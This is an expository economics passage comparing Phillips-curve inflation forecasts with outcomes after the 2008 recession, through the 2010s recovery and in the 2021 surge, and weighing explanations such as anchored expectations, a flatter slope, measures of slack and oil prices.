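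Williams had historical reasons to doubt the first forecast. US prices rose from 1934 to 1937 while unemployment averaged over 18 percent, and Japan had nine straight years of core deflation after its bubble burst, but the deflation did not keep accelerating. The San Francisco Fed's *FedViews* (2009) mentioned the models that predicted deflation but forecast core inflation of 1 percent in 2010.

The table compares forecasts of core PCE inflation with the outcomes. The policymakers' projections come from the Federal Reserve (2009). The staff's projections come from *August 2009 Bluebook and Greenbook Tables and Charts* (Federal Reserve, 2009) and a September 2010 briefing (Federal Reserve, 2010). The later model forecasts come from *Update of "The Risk of Deflation"* (Williams, 2010).

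| Forecast | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed policymakers, January 2009 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.8–1.5 | 0.7–1.5 |
| Unanchored curve, March 2009 | 0.3 | −0.8 | n/a |
| Anchored curve, March 2009 | 1.1 | 1.6 | n/a |
| SPF, early 2009 | 1.1 | 1.5 | n/a |
| Fed staff, August 2009 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Unanchored curve, April 2010 | n/a | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Anchored curve, April 2010 | n/a | 1.8 | 2.0 |
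| SPF, February 2010 | n/a | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Fed staff, September 2010 | n/a | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| **Actual** | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.8–1.9 |

All the forecasts for 2009 were too low. The unanchored curve missed by 1.4 points, and the anchored curve and the SPF by 0.6. (Williams calculated misses of 1.2 and 0.4 points from an earlier estimate of 1.5 percent for actual inflation.)

The anchored curve did less well for 2010. In the March 2009 forecasts for that year, the unanchored curve was 1.6 points too low and the anchored curve 0.8 points too high. When Williams ran both again in April 2010, the unanchored curve was the most accurate, at 0.4 points too high, compared with 0.5 for the SPF and a full point for the anchored curve. At the end of 2010, an economist could still reasonably have thought that slack was pulling inflation down and that deflation was still coming. But for 2011, the unanchored forecast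 was more than a point too low, while the anchored one was within 0.2 points.

The Fed staff did not forecast deflation even at the worst of the crisis. Their projection for 2010 inflation was lowest in March 2009, at about 0.5 percent. By August they expected 1.0 percent inflation and 9.6 percent unemployment, and the unemployment forecast was exactly right. Even in their "greater disinflation" scenario, core inflation stayed slightly above zero.

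Their large error was in forecasting inflation during the recovery. In September 2010 they projected 0.9 percent inflation for both 2011 and 2012, and early in 2011, according to Fox Business' *Factbox*, they still expected slack to keep inflation subdued in both years. Inflation in 2011 was about a percentage point higher than they had projected, just outside the 70 percent range of 0.2 to 1.7 percent that they had given in August 2009. Unemployment was about 9 percent at the end of 2011, above the 8.5 percent they had expected, but the extra slack should have lowered inflation, so it cannot explain the miss. Chudik and Martínez García found that staff and private forecasts of total CPI inflation were about equally accurate before the pandemic, so the miss probably wasn't a sign of poor forecasting in general.

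Some of the inflation forecasts were closer to actual inflation because they underestimated unemployment. Williams used an SPF projection in which unemployment peaked at 9 percent, one point below the actual peak. With the actual unemployment figures, his unanchored curve would have predicted deeper deflation in 2010 and missed by more. This helps explain why his published forecast was 1.6 points too low while Ball and Mazumder's simulation was 4.9 points too low, although the two also differ in price index, equation and starting date.

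In 2011, Ball and Mazumder forecast inflation with an accelerationist Phillips curve. Even with a flatter slope, estimated on data since 1985, the curve predicted that median CPI inflation (the rate for the item in the middle of the range of price changes) would turn negative at the end of 2011 and fall to between −1.3 and −1.9 percent by the end of 2013. A version with partly anchored expectations predicted that inflation would stay positive, but they were not confident that expectations would stay anchored while actual inflation was so low. Core PCE inflation was already close to 2 percent by the end of 2011, when the deflation was predicted to begin.

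### Was the fall in inflation unusual?

In September 2010, Williams said that, judging by past severe recessions, "I would have expected inflation to fall by twice as much". Stock and Watson (2010), however, compared six recessionary episodes since 1960, including the then-current one, in *Modeling Inflation After the Crisis* and judged that inflation had fallen only slightly less than average. According to Beckner (2010), they told the Jackson Hole conference that August that they expected inflation to fall by at least another half a percentage point by mid-2011, but did not expect deflation.

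In their averages, by the time unemployment peaked, core PCE inflation had fallen by 0.37 points for each point that unemployment rose. Once the episode had lasted half as long again, it had fallen by 0.59 points. A 5.2-point rise in unemployment therefore implied that inflation would fall by 1.9 points by the end of 2009 and 3.1 points by the end of 2010. Figures available a few months later showed falls of 0.7 and 1.6 points, which are closer to Williams's description than to theirs. But the averages are imprecise. The standard error on the second is about 1.2 points for a recession of this size, so a shortfall of 1.5 points is not strong evidence that anything had changed.

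In a published comment on Ball and Mazumder's paper, Stock defended the curve in another way. He kept their accelerationist equation but fitted it to data from 1985–2007 instead of 1960–2007, then used it to simulate inflation in the last quarter of 2010 for five price measures.

| Measure | Simulated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Core CPI | −1.05 | 0.63 |
| Median CPI | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Core PCE | 0.67 | 0.80 |
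| Total CPI | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Total PCE | 1.52 | 1.12 |

Leaving out the years before 1985 reduces the forecast error for core CPI from 4.9 points to 1.7, and the error for core PCE, the Fed's preferred core measure, nearly disappears. Stock concluded that it would be wrong to say the Phillips curve does not exist. But his chart of past recessions shows the 2007–09 recession as an outlier on both core measures and on median CPI. His simulations also stop at the end of 2010, when inflation was near its lowest. Because unemployment was still far above the natural rate, the same equation would have predicted that inflation would keep falling in 2011.

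A third defence abandons backward-looking expectations. In *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models*, Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide (2014) used a model of the whole economy in which firms set prices according to the costs they expect to face. Given data up to late 2008, the model predicted a sharp recession with inflation near 1 percent. Expected costs recovered in the model because monetary policy was loose enough to revive the economy. The paper was partly a reply to Robert Hall, who had concluded that theories based on a natural rate must be wrong. All the parts of the model existed before the crisis, but the researchers chose and ran it in 2014, when they knew how inflation had turned out.

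Correcting the Phillips curve's slope, which the 1970s data had made too steep, removes most of the predicted deflation up to 2010, but it does not account for the rise in inflation in 2011.

### The euro area

Unemployment in the euro area rose from about 7.5 percent in 2007 to about 10 percent in 2010 and, after the sovereign debt crisis, to about 12 percent in 2013. Core inflation fell from about 2 percent to 1 percent in 2010, recovered to about 1.5 percent in 2012, and fell back to nearly 1 percent in 2013. Inflation thus fell after each rise in unemployment, which fits the finding by Domenico Giannone and colleagues, cited by Stock and Watson, that a Phillips curve still operated there during the crisis. But the falls did not accumulate as an accelerationist curve implies they should. With a natural rate of 7.5 percent and a slope of −0.5, such a curve would have predicted deflation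 by about 2010 and deeper deflation every year after that.

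## Why did inflation fall so much less than predicted after 2008?

The accelerationist curve failed to predict both how little inflation fell by the end of 2010 and its rise in 2011, when unemployment was still high. A good explanation has to cover both. Economists have looked for one in nearly every part of the equation: the slope, expected inflation, the measure of slack, and the costs and finances of the firms that set prices. Most of these explanations fit 2008–10 reasonably well, but economists chose them after seeing how inflation had behaved. Stronger evidence for judging them comes from wages, earlier decades and the years after 2011.

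### A flatter slope when inflation is low

Ball and Mazumder first tried to save the accelerationist curve by letting its slope vary. Changing a price costs a firm something, so firms do it only when the old price is far enough out of date. That takes longer when inflation is low and steady than when it is high or erratic, so firms adjust less often, a fall in demand affects prices more slowly, and the curve is flatter. Ball, Gregory Mankiw and David Romer had worked out this theory in 1988 and supported it with data from 43 countries.

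US history fits the theory well. The estimated slope on the unemployment gap was about −0.23 in 1960–72, −0.65 to −0.69 in 1973–84, when inflation was high and unstable, and −0.20 to −0.25 in 1985–2007. The curve was just as flat in the 1960s, before the Federal Reserve had earned credibility, as in recent decades. This counts against the view of many economists that the Fed's credibility explains the recent flatness.

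Ball and Mazumder also replaced core CPI inflation with median CPI inflation, which ignores extreme price changes in any industry. Median inflation fell from 3.1 percent at the end of 2007 to 0.5 percent at the end of 2010. It fell more than core inflation, mainly because it started higher. Large price cuts for jewellery, car hire and hotels had lowered core inflation in 2007 without affecting the median. With both changes, the equation predicted median inflation of 0.3 percent for the end of 2010, which seemed to resolve the puzzle.

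In a published comment, Karen Dynan objected that the median mostly followed housing costs. Owners' equivalent rent, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, was the median item 52 percent of the time between 1998 and 2007, and house prices had since collapsed. Ball and Mazumder responded in part by computing a median without those rents, which still fell by 2.1 points.

Other economists doubted that the slope had changed enough to explain why inflation fell so little. In *Is the Phillips Curve Alive and Well after All?*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) estimated that the slope had shrunk by 60 to 80 percent since the mid-1980s in most versions of the equation. But the change was statistically significant only when they measured inflation with the GDP price index, not the CPI. They also looked for economic changes that could have flattened the curve that much. They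 calculated that the fall in labour's share of income would lower the slope by 10 to 15 percent, while the rise in profits would raise it by 20 to 30 percent. Less frequent price changes could at most halve it, and some data showed no fall in frequency.

The years after 2010 are harder to explain. A flatter accelerationist curve only delays deflation, so Ball and Mazumder's equation still predicted it from the end of 2011.

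### Anchored expectations

Anchored expectations would stop inflation from falling year after year. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in 2010 that deflation was unlikely partly because the public knew the Fed would resist it.

To measure how far this was true, Ball and Mazumder wrote expected inflation as a weighted average:

πᵉₜ = δ × 2.5 + (1 − δ) × (average inflation over the last four quarters)

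The parameter δ measures how firmly expected inflation is anchored at 2.5 percent. That rate for core CPI inflation corresponds to about 2 percent for core PCE inflation, which usually runs about half a point lower. If δ is 0, expected inflation follows past inflation and the Phillips curve is accelerationist. If δ is 1, expectations are fully anchored. Estimated from professional economists' forecasts, δ was near zero until the early 1990s and about 0.6 in 2007–10. Estimated from actual inflation, it had reached 0.47 by the end of 2010, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

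Even partial anchoring makes a large difference once inflation is low. Suppose inflation over the past year was 0.5 percent and δ is 0.47. Expected inflation is then 0.47 × 2.5 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 1.4 percent. With the slope of −0.24 estimated for this version, an unemployment gap of 4.4 points subtracts about 1.1 points. Predicted inflation is therefore about 0.4 percent, almost the same as the year before. The accelerationist curve would start from 0.5 percent and end below zero.

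The evidence for anchoring was nevertheless weak in early 2011. Adding anchoring to the equation made it fit 2008–10 slightly worse, because inflation had fallen more than the anchored version predicted. Stock showed that much of the evidence came from one quarter in 2004, when inflation jumped despite a weak labour market. When he held δ constant within each period, his estimate was 0.53 for 2000–04 but only 0.25 for 2005–09.

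Coibion and Gorodnichenko used professional forecasts, which had stayed close to 2 percent, to measure expected inflation, and their equation still predicted that inflation would average about zero in 2009–11. Their data began in 1981 and so included the steep disinflation of the early 1980s, which probably made their estimated slope steeper than it would have been with data from 1985 onwards. Their result shows that anchored expectations do not explain why inflation fell so little if the slope is steep, but it is weaker evidence against anchoring combined with a flat slope.

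Stock wrote in 2011 that the "real test" of the two explanations was "just around the corner." With unemployment still high, an accelerationist curve implied that inflation would stay low or fall further, while anchored expectations implied that it would rise back towards its target. Core PCE inflation rose in 2011, as anchored expectations implied, but energy and food prices rose over the same months, which makes the result less clear. Ball and Mazumder's forecast, which assumed partly anchored expectations, was still too low. It put median inflation at only 1 percent at the end of 2013, when the actual rate was around 2 percent.

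### Household expectations and the price of oil

Coibion and Gorodnichenko proposed almost the opposite, that inflation held up because expectations were *not* anchored. In the University of Michigan's consumer survey, households' expected inflation rose from a low of 2.5 percent in 2009 to around 4 percent in 2013, while the expectations of professional forecasters and financial markets stayed near 2 percent. If the people who set prices had expectations like those of households, their rising expectations offset much of the downward pressure from slack.

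Coibion and Gorodnichenko attributed the rise in household inflation expectations to oil prices. A barrel of US crude cost less than $40 in early 2009 and more than $100 two years later, and petrol is one of the prices consumers notice most. The level of oil prices accounted for more than half of the historical difference between household and professional forecasts. People who spent more on petrol also changed their inflation forecasts by more when oil prices moved, as we would expect if oil prices drove the rise. Coibion and Gorodnichenko called the increase in oil prices a "lucky break" for policymakers and argued that the disinflation would have been worse if expectations had been fully anchored.

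The weakest part of the explanation is its assumption that firms' inflation expectations resemble those of households. No survey measured US firms' expectations in numbers, so Coibion and Gorodnichenko relied on two kinds of indirect evidence. First, household forecasts mattered more than professional ones in Phillips curves fitted to pre-crisis data. Second, early results from a survey in New Zealand showed that firms' forecasts were high and varied widely, like those of US households.

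Other evidence is mixed. *A Model of the Fed's View on Inflation* (Hasenzagl, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2020) used a different statistical method and also found that large swings in oil prices move consumers' expectations and, through them, inflation. But when Stock and Watson added survey expectations, including the Michigan survey's, to their forecasting equation in 2010, the forecasts hardly changed for most of the period since 1970. The explanation also fits the period after 2011 poorly, because household expectations were still high in 2013 but core PCE inflation had fallen back to 1.3 percent, according to the figures then available.

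### Was there less slack than it seemed?

Perhaps the curve was right and the estimates of slack were too high. Dynan pointed out that the Congressional Budget Office meant its natural rate of 5.2 percent to describe the economy five years ahead, not at the time. Longer unemployment benefits and a mismatch between workers' skills and vacant jobs could have temporarily raised the natural rate. She cited an estimate by Justin Weidner and John Williams that it had risen from 5 percent to as much as 6.7 percent. With unemployment at 9.6 percent, using a natural rate of 6.7 percent instead of 5.2 percent reduces the gap from 4.4 percentage points to 2.9.

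Cutting estimated slack by a third is not enough to make an accelerationist curve fit. Coibion and Gorodnichenko calculated the natural rate that would have made their equation fit, and it had to rise almost as much as actual unemployment. That would mean nearly all the unemployment of the Great Recession was structural, so more demand could not have reduced it. But studies of how workers move in and out of jobs put the rise in the natural rate at no more than 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

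A more specific version of the argument is that inflation depends on short-term unemployment, meaning people who have been out of work for 26 weeks or less. The long-term unemployed may do little to hold down wages, because they spend less time looking for work as the months pass and employers may regard their skills as out of date. In most recessions the distinction hardly matters because short-term and long-term unemployment rise together, but after 2008 long-term unemployment rose much more. Gordon used short-term unemployment in his 2013 model and found that the Phillips curve had not flattened. His model implied that the natural rate for total unemployment had risen from 4.8 percent in 2007 to 6.5 percent. Ball and Mazumder also used short-term unemployment in a 2019 article, but combined it with inflation expectations fully anchored at the Fed's target.

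Clark (2014), in *The Importance of Trend Inflation in the Search for Missing Disinflation*, showed that the case for short-term unemployment depends on how the equation treats the trend. He estimated a small forecasting model on data for 1985–2007, gave it the actual path of unemployment from 2008 to mid-2014, and compared three versions:

| Trend inflation | Unemployment rate used | Predicted core PCE inflation |
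|---|---|---|
| Recent past inflation | Total | Falls to zero or below and stays there |
| Recent past inflation | Short-term | Close to actual |
| Professionals' 10-year forecast | Total | Close to actual |

Using short-term unemployment therefore corrects the forecasts of a model whose trend follows inflation downwards, but a model with a stable trend does not need this correction. Clark preferred the stable trend because such models had forecast better in the past. It also gave a much narrower range of uncertainty. However, inflation fell faster during the recession than his model predicted. He suggested that the collapse in food and energy prices, which the model leaves out, may have pulled core inflation down.

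Wage data provide separate evidence against the short-term unemployment explanation. If the long-term unemployed put little pressure on pay, wage growth should have held up after 2008, as price inflation did. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found, in three measures of pay, that wage growth slowed about as much as total unemployment implied. This also counts against another common explanation, that employers' reluctance to cut wages kept inflation up. Labour costs seem to have behaved normally, so whatever stopped prices from falling probably worked through firms' pricing decisions.

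### Expected costs and firms short of cash

A firm that can change its price only occasionally has to think about its costs over the whole period before the next change. In the New Keynesian Phillips curve, inflation therefore depends on all the costs that firms expect in future. Leaving out the effect of past inflation and random changes in profit margins, the version used by Del Negro and colleagues is

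πₜ = κ (mcₜ + φ Eₜmcₜ₊₁ + φ² Eₜmcₜ₊₂ + …)

Here mc is the cost of producing one more unit, measured relative to prices and to its normal level, E means "expected", and φ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Suppose costs are below normal and φ is 0.99. If firms expect the shortfall to shrink by 10 percent each quarter, the sum in brackets is about 9 times the current shortfall. If they expect it to shrink by only 3 percent, the sum is about 25 times the current shortfall. The same recession can therefore have a small or a large effect on inflation, depending on how quickly firms expect a recovery.

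Del Negro and colleagues' New Keynesian model forecast inflation of about 1 percent despite an output gap as low as −7 percent. A backward-looking Phillips curve that used the actual path of unemployment predicted inflation of about −2 percent. Costs fell much more than the New Keynesian model had predicted. But when Del Negro and colleagues gave it the actual path of costs, its inflation forecast fell only modestly, because firms in the model still expected costs to recover.

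The model also relies on very sticky prices. Its firms reconsider their prices only once every 7.7 quarters on average, which seems long compared with the findings of studies of individual prices, although they raise prices in line with past inflation in between. Ball and Mazumder had a more basic objection to this type of curve. In the version they tested, low costs in 2009 and 2010 implied that firms kept expecting inflation to rise while it was falling. They doubted that firms had made the same mistake for two years.

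Simon Gilchrist, Raphael Schoenle, Jae Sim and Egon Zakrajšek looked at firms' finances instead, in *Inflation Dynamics during the Financial Crisis* (2017). They matched the individual prices behind the US producer price index with the balance sheets of the firms that charged them. In 2008 firms with little cash raised their prices, while firms with plenty of cash cut theirs. A low price is a kind of investment because it wins customers who will buy again later. A firm that cannot borrow may have to give up those customers and charge its existing ones more.

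This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, because it compares firms in the same recession instead of fitting one line to data for the whole economy. But the difference between the firms occurred in 2008, when credit was scarcest, and most of the missing disinflation came later, as credit conditions eased. The data also cover mainly manufacturers, while services make up most of core consumer prices. A shortage of cash may explain why inflation fell slowly at first, but it does not explain the rise in 2011 well.

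### The recession gap

Stock and Watson proposed a different measure of slack in 2010. They noticed that inflation usually falls while unemployment is rising and for some time afterwards, then levels off. Their unemployment recession gap is the current unemployment rate minus its lowest value in the current and previous eleven quarters:

recession gapₜ = uₜ − min(uₜ, uₜ₋₁, …, uₜ₋₁₁)

It needs no estimate of the natural rate. The gap opens when unemployment rises and is zero when unemployment is at a three-year low, so it measures recessions and ignores booms. To forecast inflation over the next four quarters, Stock and Watson added its effect to the slow-moving trend from their UC-SV model:

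forecast = trend − 0.18 × recession gap

At the end of 2009 unemployment was 10.0 percent, 5.5 points above its low of 4.5 percent in the three-year window. This recession gap lowered the forecast by 1.0 point. If the trend was close to 2009's core PCE inflation of 1.7 percent, the forecast for 2010 was about 0.7 percent. Actual inflation was 0.8 percent.

The equation also gives another reason the Phillips curve seemed to flatten. The effect of the recession gap on next quarter's inflation was fairly stable, at −0.11 before 1984 and −0.07 afterwards. But only a fraction of that effect, 1 − θ, passes into the trend and lasts, where θ measures how steady the trend is. That fraction fell from about three quarters in the 1970s, when θ was roughly 0.25, to 15 percent in 2004, when θ was 0.85. A researcher who ignores this change could mistake it for a change in the slope. When Stock repeated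 Ball and Mazumder's estimates with the UC-SV trend, the evidence for a change in slope became much weaker for core CPI and core PCE inflation, though not for median inflation.

Stock and Watson knew that their model had clearly failed once, after the 2001 recession. It predicted that inflation would fall by 0.6 points by the end of 2004, but inflation rose by 0.5 points. At the time, Fed officials blamed the rise on energy costs and a weaker dollar. Stock and Watson leaned towards that view, although their own estimates showed that energy prices had had no effect on core inflation since the mid-1990s. They wrote that they could not rule out "a similar fortuitous rise" in the recovery then under way. Core inflation fell in the second half of 2010, as they had forecast, but by the end of 2011 it was higher than when they made the forecast.

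The three-year window also makes the recession gap close over time, even if unemployment stays high. By the end of 2011, the low unemployment rates of 2007 and 2008 had dropped out of the window, and the lowest remaining rate was 8.3 percent. The gap was then less than 1 percentage point, although unemployment was still close to 9 percent. This helps the model avoid predicting endless deflation, but Stock and Watson based the window on a pattern in past recessions, not on a theory of how firms set prices.

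### Splitting unemployment by persistence

Ashley and Verbrugge (2023), in *The Intermittent Phillips Curve*, developed the idea that recessions and booms affect inflation differently. They divided the unemployment gap into three parts:

u − u* = (highly persistent part) + (moderately persistent part) + (transient part)

The highly persistent part contains movements that take more than four years to reverse, the moderately persistent part contains those that take one to four years, and the transient part contains shorter ones. To avoid using later data, Ashley and Verbrugge separated the parts with a moving window of 36 months of past data and 12 months of published unemployment forecasts. They then estimated a separate coefficient for each part and allowed it to differ depending on whether that part was positive or negative.

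Only two of the effects were large. The moderately persistent part lowers inflation strongly when it is positive, which happens during a recession and for a few months afterwards. The highly persistent part raises inflation when it is negative, late in a long expansion. Between these periods, when unemployment is high but falling, the Phillips curve disappears. This would explain why inflation fell in 2009–10 and then stopped falling. With coefficients estimated on data up to 2006 and the actual path of unemployment as input, the model's predictions tracked inflation through the recession and the recovery.

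But Ashley and Verbrugge chose the three bands, the asymmetry and the inflation measure after the recession, when many studies had already described what a successful equation would have to explain. They report that moderate changes in the filter and the bands make little difference. Still, their data begin in 1985 and include three recessions, which gives them few episodes for estimating a curve that works only at certain stages of the business cycle.

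### Falling unemployment and low inflation, 2012–2019

The long recovery provides a second test, this time with unemployment falling rather than rising as it did in 2009. US unemployment fell from over 8 percent to about 3.5 percent, and inflation barely moved. The next table shows what the simple annual curves introduced at the start of this subject predict for those years, with a slope of −0.2 and a natural rate of 5 percent. The accelerationist curve starts from inflation of 1.9 percent in 2011. The last column gives approximate core PCE inflation at the end of each year, from revised official statistics.

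| Year | Average unemployment | Accelerationist | Anchored at 2 percent | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2014 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2016 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2018 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2019 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Even with a flat slope, the accelerationist curve fails again, with forecasts about a percentage point too low for most of the period. The anchored curve is never far wrong, but it predicts a steady rise of almost a point that did not occur. A constant forecast of 2 percent would have done at least as well. Lowering the natural rate to 4 percent would bring the 2019 forecast close to 2 percent, but it would further lower the 2012 forecast, which was already too low. Anchoring thus explains why inflation stayed near 2 percent, and these years give little evidence that slack affected it at all. However, a central bank that successfully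 offsets slack can produce the same flat pattern.

The claim that slack was small after 2008 explains inflation less well from 2014 on. If the natural rate was 6.5 percent, unemployment fell below it in 2014 and was almost 3 points below it by 2019. With the stable, fairly steep slope that Gordon found, inflation should have risen year after year, unless the natural rate fell as quickly as it had risen. Using short-term unemployment to measure slack has a similar problem. Short-term unemployment was near its historical norm by 2014, and Clark noted that models using it tended to project higher inflation than models using the total rate, but inflation stayed below 2 percent.

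The oil explanation fits better, because oil prices collapsed between mid-2014 and early 2016, and core inflation was at its lowest of the period, a little over 1 percent, in 2015. Hasenzagl and colleagues attribute the inflation puzzles of the 2010s largely to energy prices. In their model, the Phillips curve is stable and steep, but energy prices often outweigh its effect on inflation. The steep curve relies on the assumption that potential output had been weakening since about 2000, so that there was less slack than official estimates showed. But the model estimates potential output, the output gap and the energy effect together, partly from inflation itself, so its good fit has the same weakness as Gordon's adjusted natural rate.

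Stock and Watson's recession gap was close to zero throughout these years, so their equation forecast only the trend. It did not fail, but these years did not test it either, because they had designed it to exclude the effects of booms. Ashley and Verbrugge go further and estimate that inflation in 2019 was not too low, given how slowly it returns to its trend. This result depends partly on their use of trimmed-mean PCE inflation, which leaves out the largest price rises and falls each month. That measure was about 2 percent in 2019, while core PCE inflation was about 1.6 percent.

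The euro area had the same two puzzles, but Elena Bobeica and Marek Jarociński concluded in *Missing Disinflation and Missing Inflation* (2019) that the two had different causes. They used a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each of several variables from the past values of all of them. Once the model included both domestic and foreign influences, neither the small fall in inflation after 2008 nor the low inflation of 2012–14 was surprising. US inflation strongly affected euro-area inflation during the Great Recession, while domestic weakness explained much of the low inflation afterwards. Their result is a reason not to explain either episode with a single domestic gap. But a model with more variables can more easily fit a known outcome, and a forecaster would have had to predict the foreign variables too.

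### Which explanations could have failed?

Economists applied nearly all of these explanations to the crisis after they knew that deflation had not come. The theory of a varying slope does date from 1988, and research on long-term unemployment and inflation from 2005 or earlier. But an economist in 2011 could choose among dozens of existing ideas, and naturally chose those that fitted what had happened. Economists later used only a few of the explanations to predict inflation in advance.

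| Prediction | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored curve: core PCE inflation of 1.6 percent in 2010 (Williams) | March 2009 | Too high by 0.8 points |
| Anchored curve: 2.0 percent in 2011 (Williams) | April 2010 | Within 0.2 points |
| Recession gap: a further fall of 0.5 points by the third quarter of 2011 | August 2010 | Fell, then recovered fully by the end of 2011 |
| Flat accelerationist curve: deflation from the end of 2011 | Early 2011 | Wrong |
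| Partly anchored curve: median CPI inflation of 1 percent at the end of 2013 | Early 2011 | No deflation, but about a point too low |
| Stable survey trend: core PCE inflation rises gradually to 2016 | 2014 | Dipped in 2015, then rose |

The forecasts that assumed a stable trend did best, and the one that let the trend follow inflation down without limit did worst. Anchored expectations combined with a flat slope are therefore the best-supported explanation, and this explanation requires no new measure of slack. Oil prices may well have helped keep inflation up in 2010 and 2011. However, anchored expectations and a flat slope do not explain inflation during the recession itself very well, because Williams's anchored curve missed the low point of 2010 and Clark's model also responded too slowly to the fall.

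However, the data from the 2010s fit two explanations of a flat slope. The whole curve may have become flat, or it may be flat only where unemployment is high and inflation is low, because firms and workers resist price and wage cuts, and still be steep where labour is scarce. *Low Inflation Bends the Phillips Curve* (2019) found that the two versions explained the previous sixty years of inflation equally well. They predict different inflation when unemployment is very low, and the study suggested that the next few years might show which was right.

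## What did forecasters expect during and after the COVID-19 recession, and where did the errors come from?

Forecasters entered the COVID-19 recession with the model that had best fitted the years after 2008, a flat Phillips curve with anchored inflation expectations. In early 2021 most expected inflation of about 2 percent, but core PCE inflation that year was 4.6 percent. Bad forecasts of unemployment explain very little of the miss. Unemployment fell about as fast as the Federal Reserve staff had expected, and when the staff later put the actual figures into their equation, it still predicted only a small part of the surge.

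### Why a flat, anchored curve cannot predict high inflation

Besides assuming a stable trend and a small slope, the Fed staff expected supply shocks other than import prices to have little effect on core inflation, as Peneva and colleagues explain. This expectation fit the recent record, in which wide swings in commodity prices since the 1980s had not moved core inflation much. Even the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, which disrupted supply chains, had only a small and brief effect on US inflation.

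The experience after 2008 was central to the belief in a flat curve. In February 2021 the US government was planning $1.9 trillion of new spending, later called the American Rescue Plan. Gopinath (2021), then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argued in *Structural Factors and Central Bank Credibility Limit Inflation Risks* that a lasting surge in inflation was unlikely. She pointed out that US unemployment had fallen from 10 percent in 2009 to 3.5 percent in 2019, yet inflation had hardly changed. The IMF's preliminary estimate was that the plan would raise GDP by a cumulative 5 to 6 percent over three years but leave PCE inflation at only about 2.25 percent in 2022. Actual inflation that year was about 6 percent. Gopinath had added that pent-up demand could make projections based on recent decades wrong.

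The clearest account of why such forecasts were so low comes from Furman (2022), in *Why Did (Almost) No One See the Inflation Coming?* Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised President Obama, took a slope of −0.17 from a 2021 study by Laurence Ball and others. He then asked what the curve would predict if unemployment fell to 1 percent, which he considered probably impossible. With a natural rate of 3.5 percent, the tight labour market adds

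0.17 × (3.5 − 1) ≈ 0.4 percentage points

to inflation. If people expect core CPI inflation of 2.5 percent, the forecast is therefore 2.9 percent. A higher natural rate of 4.5 percent raises it only to 3.1 percent.

Unemployment cannot fall below zero, so with a natural rate of 3.5 percent, low unemployment can add at most 0.6 percentage points to inflation on this curve. Core CPI inflation was 5.0 percent at the end of 2021. The curve could predict that figure from the labour market alone only if unemployment were almost 15 points below the natural rate. The flat slope and fixed trend that had prevented false forecasts of deflation after 2008 also prevented the curve from predicting high inflation without supply shocks or a change in expectations.

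Furman imagined the government giving every household $100,000 in 2019. An economist using the flat Phillips curve would predict inflation of about 3 percent, because in the equation extra spending affects prices only by reducing unemployment. Raising the payment to $1 million would not change the forecast much, since unemployment would already be as low as it could go.

Furman also considered changes to the slack term. A study of US states by Jonathon Hazell and others suggested a slope closer to −0.3. The pandemic had also probably raised the natural rate temporarily, because people need time to find new jobs. But with a slope of −0.3, raising the natural rate from 3.5 to 5 percent adds less than half a point to predicted inflation. Furman thought that all the plausible changes together could add at most about one point. They also would not explain why inflation was lower in Europe than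 in the United States. Employment had recovered better in Europe, so the curve predicted higher inflation there.

### The Fed staff's forecasts

The staff's first error was in the opposite direction. Core PCE inflation was 1.4 percent in 2020, lower than their equation could explain. They attributed the difference to social distancing, which had reduced demand in ways labour-market figures might not fully capture.

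The table shows how their forecasts of core PCE inflation changed. Each forecast covers the four quarters ending in the fourth quarter of the year, except the one made in July 2021, which covers the twelve months to December.

| Forecast made in | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2.2 | about 2 |
| July 2021 | 3.1 | n/a |
| October 2021 | 4.0 | n/a |
| January 2022 | 4.6 (estimate) | 2.8 |
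| March 2022 | n/a | 3.8 |
| **Actual** | 4.6 | about 5 |

In March 2021 the staff were optimistic about the recovery. They expected GDP to grow 6.5 percent that year, more than it did, and unemployment to fall below 3 percent by the end of 2022. They also raised their inflation forecast above what the simple linear equation implied, for 2021 because of supply bottlenecks and for 2022 and 2023 in case the curve became steeper at very low unemployment. Both are now leading explanations of the surge. But the adjustments were small, because the staff expected the bottlenecks to be brief, had almost no experience of an economy that tight, and had past data that suggested only a moderate steepening. Their inflation forecast for 2021 was still 2.4 percentage points too low.

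In the three months to June, core prices rose at an annual rate of nearly 6.7 percent. Motor vehicles and travel-related services accounted for more than 70 percent of the acceleration since March. A worldwide semiconductor shortage was holding back car production, and travel prices were recovering from their collapse in 2020. The staff reasonably considered both temporary and expected inflation to slow over the rest of the year.

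Core inflation did slow for a few months, averaging about 0.25 percent a month from July to September, down from about 0.55 percent from April to June, although the Delta variant had also slowed the economy. By October the staff thought the bottlenecks were worse than they had realised, and raised their 2021 forecast by nearly half a point. They still believed the worst was over, and expected supply constraints to stop adding to inflation by the middle of 2022 and then to lower it slightly as shortages ended.

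Instead, monthly inflation rose again to about 0.45 percent in the last quarter of 2021 and spread to more goods and services. Unemployment fell from 4.7 percent in September to 3.9 percent in December, but far fewer people had returned to the labour force than the staff had expected. In January 2022 the staff forecast 2.8 percent inflation for that year. Two months later they raised the forecast by a percentage point, after another high monthly inflation figure, a jump in import prices and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They had also started to give more weight to a model that used rents on new leases, which affect the official measure of housing costs only after a delay. The new forecast was still more than a percentage point too low.

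The staff did warn that inflation could be higher, but they greatly underestimated how high. In March 2021 they prepared a scenario with much stronger price pressures and unanchored expectations, in which total PCE inflation was 2.4 percent at the end of 2022. Actual inflation was 6 percent.

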